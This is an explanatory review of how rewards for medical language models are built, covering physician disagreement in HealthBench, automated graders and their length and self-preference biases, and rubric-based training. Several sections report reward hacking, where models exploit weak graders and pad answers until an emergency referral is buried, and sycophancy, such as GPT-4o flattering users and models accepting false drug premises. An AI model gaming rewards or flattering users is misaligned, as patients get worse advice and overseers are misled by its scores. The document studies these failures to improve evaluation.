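Patient outcomes come too late to score most answers, so nearly every practical reward depends at some point on physicians' judgement, and physicians often disagree. Suppose ten physicians read the message about the feverish baby, and six would send the family to hospital tonight while four would have them watch the baby at home. The developer has to turn that split into a numerical reward.

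On one view, the question has a right answer, and each verdict is that answer plus some error. Physicians get tired, misread messages or know less about newborns than about adults. Such errors tend to cancel out, so the developer should average more verdicts or have the physicians discuss the case until they agree. On the other view, the four may have noticed something the six missed, or may care more about sparing a healthy baby a night in an emergency department. A single label discards this information, and a model trained on it will sound certain about cases on which physicians are divided.

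### What divides HealthBench's physicians

To check HealthBench's automated grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met the 34 criteria that recur across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35% of cases.

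The researchers then asked why the verdicts varied. If each "met" counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0, the verdicts have a variance, a measure of their spread. Part of the variance arises because some physicians are more lenient than others, and part because some criteria are harder to meet. A statistical model estimates both parts and the remainder that neither explains.

| Source of the spread in verdicts | Share of variance |
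|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the case | 81.8% |

The last figure includes more than disagreement among physicians. Because the model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, the figure also reflects cases where one answer clearly met a criterion and another clearly didn't. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. By this rough calculation, physicians' differences over the same case account for about three-fifths of the total variance.

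Replacing strict physicians would barely reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But leniency is an average, so two physicians could pass the same share of answers and still disagree about many of them, for example if one always wants a referral and the other always wants reassurance.

Most attempts to predict disagreement failed. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a program that used features such as length and wording picked out the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Missing information predicted disagreement better. For 711 conversations, physicians had separately agreed on whether the message involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

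| Uncertainty in the message | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This result fits neither view well. Pure error wouldn't cluster around incomplete messages, and if physicians disagreed mainly because medicine is uncertain, medical ambiguity should have raised the odds much more than missing context did.

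The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not what the patient should do, so they might easily agree that an answer "says the evidence is unsettled" even if they would treat the patient differently. OpenAI had chosen these 34 criteria because physicians agreed that they mattered, so the data probably understate conflicts over values. In 94.1% of cases there were exactly two graders, so most disputes were one against one and can't show whether physicians in general would divide evenly or nine to one.

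Language models assigned each case's medical specialty and sorted the criteria into types, which weakens the findings on those features. The uncertainty categories came from physicians, so the main result doesn't depend on the models' labels.

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had two oncologists judge proposed treatments for 50 invented lung cancer patients. The researchers chose 30 of the cases because AI systems had disagreed on them. The oncologists agreed on 34 of the 50. In seven of the other 16, the record was incomplete. One oncologist insisted on knowing the patient's fitness and earlier treatment, while the other was satisfied that the drug matched the tumour's mutation. Supplying the missing facts might have ended those disputes, but they began because the two oncologists had different standards for how much a doctor needs to know.

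### Biopsies, depression and rashes

Physicians also disagree when no AI is involved. In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), pathologists matched an expert panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous (*Progress in Medicine*, 2015). The three panel members were unanimous on only 75% of cases before they conferred (HealthDay, 2015).

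Much of the disagreement over atypia looks like noise. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread the same biopsies months later and repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer and 53% of the time for atypia. If pathologists contradict their own readings of atypia almost as often as they contradict the panel, a dissenting vote is weak evidence of a difference in medical philosophy.

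Psychiatric diagnosis varies just as widely. In trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, clinicians assessed the same patients on separate occasions. Agreement between the assessments, measured by kappa, was 0.28 for major depression, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views, reports kappas of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder.

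Psychiatrists also differ over what good help looks like. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers from language models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then used eight five-point scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if raters always give the same marks and near 0 if the marks depend on the rater or chance rather than the answer. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more over suicide than over attention disorders.

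Interviews helped explain the lowest figure, which was for setting boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because almost none reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Jafari and colleagues argue that the average of 3 reflects neither standard.

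This is good evidence of a real difference in values, though the difference matters less for training than the low correlations suggest. This form of the correlation falls when one rater is stricter than another. In GRPO, a constant difference in strictness cancels out if the same psychiatrists rate every answer to a message. The remaining difference is one psychiatrist's preference for answers that include a reminder, and the developer has to decide whether to train for it.

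By contrast, the physicians who rated actions for NOHARM agreed closely. They judged specific actions for a patient whom another doctor had described, so they probably had to make fewer assumptions.

### Turning a split into a reward

A majority vote suits the view that disagreement is noise. It gives a reward of 1 to a reply that agrees with most of the physicians and 0 to any other. According to *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), the majority vote of a panel of clinicians cancels out individual variability. But small panels are unreliable when opinion is divided. If 60% of all physicians favour hospital and the rest favour home care, a random panel of three will vote for home care 35% of the time, and a panel of 11 will do so 25% of the time. Some panels produce no majority. In Rikhye et al. (2024), *Closing the AI generalization gap by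 adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, three dermatologists disagreed completely on 40.7% of clinic cases.

A developer can give more weight to physicians who seem more reliable. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes STAPLE, a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy and the true answer together. The gain over a simple vote may be small. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) compared a similar estimate with a majority vote of four dermatologists, one of whom often differed from the other three. The two methods agreed or nearly agreed on 200 of 204 images. Weighting by estimated reliability also assumes a single true answer, so a consistent minority view can be wrongly treated as carelessness.

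In adjudication, physicians discuss the case and settle on one answer. For *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures*, three pathologists read 240 slides separately and then agreed on diagnoses in a series of meetings. Discussion can correct an oversight, and pathologists reading a biopsy are at least looking for a fact about the tissue. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help with their psychiatrists, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible standard.

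To preserve disagreement among physicians, the developer can make the reward equal to the share who approve. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) describes measures that score a model against such proportions instead of a single label. A reward model must then learn to recognise disputes, which ordinary ones do badly. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied general chatbot conversations and found that reward models preferred one answer about as decisively when people had split as when they had agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority's choice didn't solve the problem. The paper's alternative predicts both an average reward and how widely people's opinions vary. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair of answers, it identified the disputed pair 61.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing, compared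 with 45.8% for an ordinary model trained on majority votes.

The developer could also train a separate reward for each group of physicians. Jafari and colleagues suggest that raters state their clinical approach before they begin, so that a crisis line, for instance, could give more weight to raters whose approach suits its callers. The developer of a public chatbot can't choose weights this way, because it doesn't know who will write next.

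If the physicians split because the parent didn't give the baby's age, the reward can instead give credit for asking. The following invented example applies three of these rules to the six-to-four split. The reply "Go" sends the family to hospital. "Stay" recommends a night at home and lists the danger signs. "Ask" asks for the baby's age and temperature, and gives NICE's two-hour rule for the youngest babies. All ten physicians want the danger signs in the reply, so listing them adds 0.3 under every rule. The physicians voted only on hospital or home, so "Ask" earns nothing under the first two rules. Under the third, asking earns 1 and firm advice without the facts earns nothing.

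| Rule | Go | Stay | Ask | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | Go |
| Share of physicians who approve | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | Stay |
| Credit for the missing question | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Ask |

The majority vote trains the model as though all ten physicians had chosen hospital. The share gives the four dissenters some weight, but here a list of danger signs settles a dispute about a possible emergency. Without the extra 0.3, "Go" would win under the share as well, and a model that maximised its reward would recommend hospital every time, not six times in ten. The share favours "Go" less strongly than the majority vote does, but GRPO removes that difference when it divides by the standard deviation, unless the developer leaves that step out. In a group with only these two kinds of reply, rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 then give the same advantages as 1 and 0.

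The third rule makes sense only if a missing fact caused the split. Suppose the parent had said the baby was five months old and given the temperature, and the physicians had still split six to four. Asking another question would only delay the answer, and a good reply would probably explain the choice.

### Paying for the right question

Models differ greatly in how readily they ask for missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) includes 1,362 patient safety cases in which a fact is missing. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI asked about one question per case, while three specialised medical models almost never asked. Instructions alone can help. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt that tells models to identify missing information, ask about it when needed, and check for mistaken premises. The prompt raised the HealthBench Professional scores of all four models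 tested.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a reward for asking about missing facts. They removed important facts from questions with known answers and listed what they had removed. Before the last turn, the model loses 2 points for answering and 0.8 for a question about none of the missing facts. It earns 0.8 for asking about some of them and 1 for asking about all. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and another question loses 2. Training improved accuracy, but the reward assumes that something is missing, so it would penalise the model for answering a complete message before the last turn.

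Not every missing fact deserves the same credit. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ProMed*, value each one by how much it raises the model's estimated probability of the correct answer, averaged over many orders in which the facts could arrive. This method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory and allows for facts that matter only in combination. The reward is

reward = α × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) + β × value of the facts obtained

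where α and β set the balance between the two parts. The trained model did 54.45% better than models that answered at once, and 6.29% better than the best earlier methods. But the calculation needs a known correct answer, so it can't value a question when physicians would still disagree with all the facts in hand. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) gets round this by rewarding the model for seeking the information that experts went on to seek in real consultations.

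A reward for questions could also produce a model that asks too many. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models simulated patients with varying amounts of information. Qwen asked for more information in half of the 50 cases even when it had all the facts, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time when it chose which fact to learn and 57% when it received a random one. However, it wasn't reliably more likely to be right when it chose. The reward for a question should therefore depend on whether the answer could change the advice, as the baby's age could.

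Graders who dislike clarifying questions may cancel out a reward for asking them. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score replies to ambiguous requests, replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, and those that covered several possible meanings averaged 8.48.

### What would settle the dispute

Borgohain and Mariathas's first priority is to have physicians grade the same answer twice, in separate sessions. If physicians reverse their own verdicts about as often as they contradict a colleague, most of the disagreement is noise and averaging is the right response. Based on the biopsy study, the two researchers think this inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the variance their model left unexplained. Jafari's psychiatrists also rated each answer only once, so we can't tell from that study either whether a rating reflects a firm standard or a passing judgement.

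Researchers could add the missing facts to incomplete messages and have physicians grade answers to the new versions. If disagreement fell from 28% to near the 13% found for messages without uncertainty, that would strongly support rewarding models for asking for missing facts.

Testing whether physicians disagree because of their values would require complete cases and perhaps ten graders for each. Before grading, every physician would state how many times worse they consider a missed emergency than an unnecessary hospital visit. If those ratios predicted who voted for the hospital, collecting more votes would only measure how common each ratio is among physicians. The developer would still have to choose a ratio or defer to the parent's priorities.

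## Can an automated grader stand in for a physician?

Training needs far more verdicts than physicians can give, so a language model has to supply them. There is no answer key for testing this grader, so researchers check whether it agrees with physicians as closely as they agree with one another.

### Measuring agreement

A simple percentage can flatter a grader. HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything as met, without reading a word, would agree with them 77% of the time. Macro F1 exposes this trick. It calculates F1, the combination of precision and recall used in the NOHARM score, separately for each verdict and takes the average:

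macro F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

A grader that marks every criterion as met has an F1 score of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met". Its macro F1, the average of the two, is therefore about 0.44.

Kappa, which measures only agreement beyond chance, would be 0 for the lazy grader. Kappa can be modest even when raw agreement is high. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's criteria into types, the models agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have given 65%, so kappa was only 0.43.

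| Test and grader | Measure | Grader with physicians | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | macro F1 | 0.709 | roughly the same |
| ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 | macro F1 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| ClinConsensus, Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | macro F1 | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| NOHARM, Gemini models | weighted kappa | 0.804 | 0.784 |

NOHARM's kappa is weighted because its grader can also mark an action as partly addressed, and verdicts that nearly match count as a smaller disagreement. Wu and colleagues based the kappa on 1,410 verdicts from three physicians. The kappa barely changed when a Claude model did the final review.

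### A low ceiling

Graders already agree with physicians as often as physicians agree with one another. But physicians disagree so often that a grader can meet this standard and still make many mistakes. Suppose each physician is right on 85% of yes-or-no verdicts and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then agree 74.5% of the time. A grader that is wrong 15% of the time, also independently, would agree with a physician equally often, while a perfect grader would agree 85% of the time. The trained grader in *ClinConsensus* agreed with physicians more often than they agreed with one another, probably because it learned from many physicians and their individual quirks cancelled out.

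A grader's measured agreement also depends on which physicians it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. The kappas it compared came from ten of them and had a median of 0.78. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Agreement figures also don't show what kinds of mistakes a grader makes. On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1's macro F1 was nearly as high as that of two groups of physicians, but it was much stricter, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met while they marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A narrower fault is even harder to detect. If a grader passes every confidently stated dose, and 3% of answers contain a wrong one, the fault lowers its agreement on the dose criterion by at most three percentage points.

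Graders and physicians can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations that graders and clinicians gave for calling an answer incomplete. When both gave that verdict, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one case about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A model trained on the grader's verdict would learn a different lesson from one trained on the clinician's, even though the two verdicts count as agreement.

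### Why single verdicts are easier

Automated graders do much better when they check a reply against a concrete criterion than when they judge whether the whole reply is complete. The criterion already contains the medical knowledge, but to judge completeness a grader has to know what a paediatrician would want to see. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items. DeLucia's team asked three models to rate the completeness of whole answers. On 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, the models separated complete from incomplete answers barely better than chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. The models were GPT-5 mini and two older open models, so today's best graders would probably do better.

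Other studies of overall scores are more encouraging. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a model's scores for patient intake notes correlated with physicians' at 0.66 to 0.86 on one set of cases. Graders whose scores correlate tend to rank answers similarly, though one may still score everything higher.

Models use numerical scales very differently. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score medical answers for seven kinds of harm. One model's average score for social harm was about twice the panel's, while another's score for harmful misinformation was 0.4 times the panel's. They cite a study by Nasser that found almost no agreement between models on absolute scores.

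### When the rubric is at fault

A grader can apply a criterion faithfully and still produce a misleading score if the criterion is badly written. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) used language models to check the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional for eight common flaws. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria as bundled, meaning that one item combines several requirements, and 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, meaning that they test the wrong thing or demand something too narrow.

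Those rates depend a lot on which model does the flagging. Across five models, the share of criteria flagged as bundled ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of rubrics flagged as easy to game ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. Average kappas between pairs of models were only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the flaw. Yet models agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. A majority of the five models flagged 11.3% of criteria as bundled and 55.9% as misaligned or rigid. No physician checked these labels, and some "rigid" criteria may be good medicine, since a parent who asks only about a dose of fever medicine still needs to hear the danger signs.

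Dixit and Hosseini then measured how bundling affects scores. They split each bundled criterion into separate items, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader re-mark the same answers. Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby gives 4 points for asking the baby's age and 6 for mentioning at least one of three danger signs: trouble breathing, unusual drowsiness, or a rash that doesn't fade when pressed. After splitting, each sign is worth 2 points. The table shows the scores of replies that all ask the baby's age.

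| Signs mentioned | "At least one of" | Split into three items | "All of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Two | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In training, the "at least one of" version gives a model no reason to mention a second sign, and the "all of" version gives no credit for a second sign unless the reply also includes the third.

Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores on affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on the answering model and the grader. Splitting "all of" criteria raised scores on affected conversations by 18.9 points. A grader that was simply stricter or more lenient would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction, so the wording of the rubric must explain most of the change.

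Across the whole test, splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their ranking stayed the same under two graders. On MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health conversations, splitting mostly raised scores. More than half of the "at least one of" items there are penalties, and after splitting, an answer with one of several listed faults loses only part of the points.

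Splitting a criterion doesn't always improve it. If the criterion asks for at least one of two suitable antibiotics, the split version rewards a model for recommending both. Dixit and Hosseini accept that the original wording may be what the physician intended, so a clinician has to decide each case.

### Length, family and tone

Automated graders also respond to qualities that no criterion mentions, such as length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American physicians, and had each model rank all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the researchers controlled for which model wrote them. Longer answers may be better, but the paper also cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long clinical answers still scored highly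 when paired with unrelated questions.

Length bias varies between graders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested graders on general rather than medical questions and found that three models preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. A length adjustment that suits one grader may therefore be wrong for another.

All eight models in the medical study also favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model. The models can't all have been right, because the places in a ranking of eight must average 4.5, and the models' average place for their own answers was about 3.4. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference, and showing the models which model had written each answer reduced the bias only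 slightly. The models may be responding to a familiar style. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't yet show which model's rankings come closest to theirs.

Checklists reduce this favouritism but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found it even in programming tasks, where a test either passes or fails. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had, although it rarely made such mistakes overall. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and one small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11. The two Llama models showed no such preference. The researchers measured these gaps against the majority vote of five models, not against physicians.

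The bias was stronger for penalties than for positive criteria, and stronger for emergency referrals than for many other subjects. A medical reward depends on verdicts about penalties and emergency referrals to discourage dangerous advice. Graders that share a model's training may also share its gaps in knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a GPT grader can pass a medical error in a GPT answer because neither model recognises it.

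Their review also describes graders that treat an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility and reward fluent writing even when it contains factual errors. The evidence on tone is thinner than the evidence on length or self-preference, but the danger is similar to that with lay raters, who can trust a wrong answer because it reads well.

### One company, three roles

OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, commissioned HealthBench's rubrics and chose GPT-4.1 as the grader. This conflict of interest can distort the results without anyone cheating, because the company decides which conversations to include, how to instruct the grader and how much to adjust for length, and it naturally first notices the problems that affect its own models. OpenAI's models also served as graders in 67% of the studies that Li's team reviewed, so its influence extends beyond its own tests.

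GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 3.8 points on HealthBench Professional, about as much as GPT-5 added to its own score in Pombal's study. Astra's lead may still be real, because Pombal's team studied a different test, and the two OpenAI models they included did not favour each other on it. But a second grader from another company should check a lead this small.

Wu's team made such a check. Gemini models grade the NOHARM answers, and OpenAI's models still scored best among general-purpose models when Claude and Gemini graders marked the answers. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, used a rival's model, GPT-5.1, as the main grader for ClinConsensus. This keeps Alibaba's models from grading Qwen, but it may favor OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came first. A panel of graders from several companies would be better, with physicians marking a sample of the answers. Wu and colleagues also call for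 safety tests that AI companies don't develop themselves.

### Ranking models and rewarding one

An imperfect grader can still rank models well because random errors shrink when averaged over many answers. Suppose grading errors typically shift an answer's score by 20 points. Over 5,000 conversations, the error in the gap between two models is only about 0.4 points, so a 5-point lead is safe. Errors that affect every model equally also cancel out, which helps explain why splitting bundled criteria left the ranking unchanged. When *ClinConsensus* switched between its strict and trained graders, four of the top five models stayed the same. A grader from an unrelated company is probably good enough for choosing between models that differ clearly.

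GRPO compares the scores of individual answers to the same question. If two answers really differ by 5 points and the errors are as large as before, the better answer gets the higher score only about 57% of the time. Even physicians' rubrics often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used rubrics by different clinicians to rank ten outputs for the same case, and two clinicians' rubrics typically put only about 69% to 79% of the pairs of outputs in the same order.

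Random grading errors tend to cancel out over many training steps, but the model learns to exploit consistent ones, so the confident wrong dose that appeared in 3% of answers may become common. The grader's published agreement with physicians would then no longer apply, because it was measured on a different mix of answers. Li and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered ones.

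Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, though they haven't tested this in training. They found that a majority vote of several models reduced the bias without eliminating it. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa take the median of five models' scores, so one extreme score can't decide the result. Neither method corrects a mistake that most of the models share. A developer who uses a grader as a reward therefore needs physicians to keep checking new answers during training, especially the highest-scoring ones, because the answers the grader overrates will be concentrated there.

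## Does training a model to score higher make its advice better?

Every proposal for a medical reward assumes that a model with a higher score gives better advice. Researchers test this by training a model on one score and then judging its answers another way. Most published experiments use checklists, but an early warning came from a model trained on users' approval.

### Approval as the target

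In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that limited flattery.

Researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes it as helpfulness taken too far, since assuming that the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and thought that training was the likely cause. It also gives the example of a patient with an irrational fear of infection who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic model may list unlikely routes of infection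 and add soothing words. The patient may well rate that reply highly, but it confirms the fear that treatment is meant to reduce.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would accept a false medical premise that they had the knowledge to reject. Its requests treated the generic and brand names of 50 drugs as different medicines, such as a request to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the names almost perfectly. Llama3-70B did best, refusing 21.

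The models mostly had the information they needed to reject the requests, but the prompt had to allow it. When the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Training also helped GPT-4o mini, which refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs after training on 300 examples, compared with 12 before. But the trained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests.

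These models are old, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare versions from before and after training on approval, so they can't show that this training caused the problem. But training on approval is unlikely to fix it, because someone who believes that acetaminophen and Tylenol are different drugs may prefer a confident comparison to a reply that corrects the mistake.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) introduced the standard account of what happens when a model is trained too far on a proxy reward. They trained models on a proxy and tracked a second reward that stood in for the true one. The proxy reward kept rising, while the second reward rose, levelled off and then fell. In this pattern, a higher proxy score means better answers early in training and worse answers later.

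### Higher scores on HealthBench

A checklist should be harder to exploit than approval because each criterion is specific. Training on one can raise a model's score. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and had the model grade its own answers against the physicians' criteria. Its score on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, rose from 0.147 to 0.500, compared with 0.462 for GPT-5.

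The model improved most clearly in completeness and context awareness. Its answers also grew until they reached the length limit, and became less concise and harder to read. Such a large gain on physicians' criteria probably reflects some improvement in the advice. But the training and test questions came from the same collection, with criteria written in the same way, so the score doesn't show whether a physician reading without the checklist would prefer the new answers.

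### Grading errors and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, some of whom had developed *Rubrics as Rewards*, investigated this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions with machine-written rubrics from the RubricHub collection. GPT-4o mini, a cheap and fairly weak grader, graded the answers in one run, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded them in another. Three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then checked the same answers against the same criteria, without affecting the training.

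Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated

undeserved share = new credit that all three checkers reject / all new credit

With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The model probably made the easier real improvements first and then gained more and more from the grader's mistakes. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Under the weak grader, the share rose by about as much in larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

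HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. With the weak grader, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level. Even the weakly graded model therefore ended better than it started by HealthBench's criteria.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, only implied what was required, or made a related but different claim. For example, if the criterion was "says that a baby under three months with a fever must be seen within two hours", a grader might accept "young babies with a fever may need to see a doctor".

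Using three leading models to check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud's team also developed a cheaper warning sign. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a program compares how likely the model is to write the same words with and without the rubric. As training succeeds, the two probabilities move closer together. In every run, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the three checkers' score peaked. The weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop. A developer can use the warning sign to detect when a model has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not to judge whether those criteria are the right ones.

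That second problem appeared in the run with the strong grader. The three leading models compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and did the same for HealthBench questions.

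| Rating without a rubric | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the model learned to add sentences that earned points, and its answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They also contained more false claims. The answers met 60% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional, up from 26% before training, yet the judges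 rated them as slightly less safe than before.

The judges' instructions account for some of the reversal. Judges were told to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The factual scale was based on the number of errors, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same proportion of its claims were wrong. That seems a reasonable standard for medical advice, since a patient could act on any of the false claims, but a physician who valued thoroughness might have given longer answers higher scores.

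The reversal was also smaller on HealthBench. On the 718 questions where both methods produced a winner, the judges chose the trained model 68% of the time when they used the rubric and the untrained model 57% of the time when they didn't. Each configuration was trained only once, so chance in training could also have affected the size of the gap.

### How adding up points can hide a missed emergency

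Even a complete rubric can reward the wrong answer if a developer just adds up the points. Suppose the rubric for a sick newborn gives 5 points for sending the family to hospital and 2 points for each of nine easy items, such as mentioning fluids and suggesting a thermometer, for a total of 23. An answer with all nine easy items but with advice to keep the baby at home scores 18 points (78%), while an answer with only the sentence "take the baby to hospital now" scores 5 (22%).

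Tripling the points for the decision doesn't correct this. The total becomes 33, and the dangerous answer still scores 55%, compared with 45% for the other answer. A model that often gets the decision wrong can raise its score more reliably by earning points on the easy items, even though doing everything would earn full marks.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested how much this addition matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade its answers for coverage, the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness, the score on HealthBench Consensus. The Consensus criteria were not used in training and concern matters such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

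One test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,900 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

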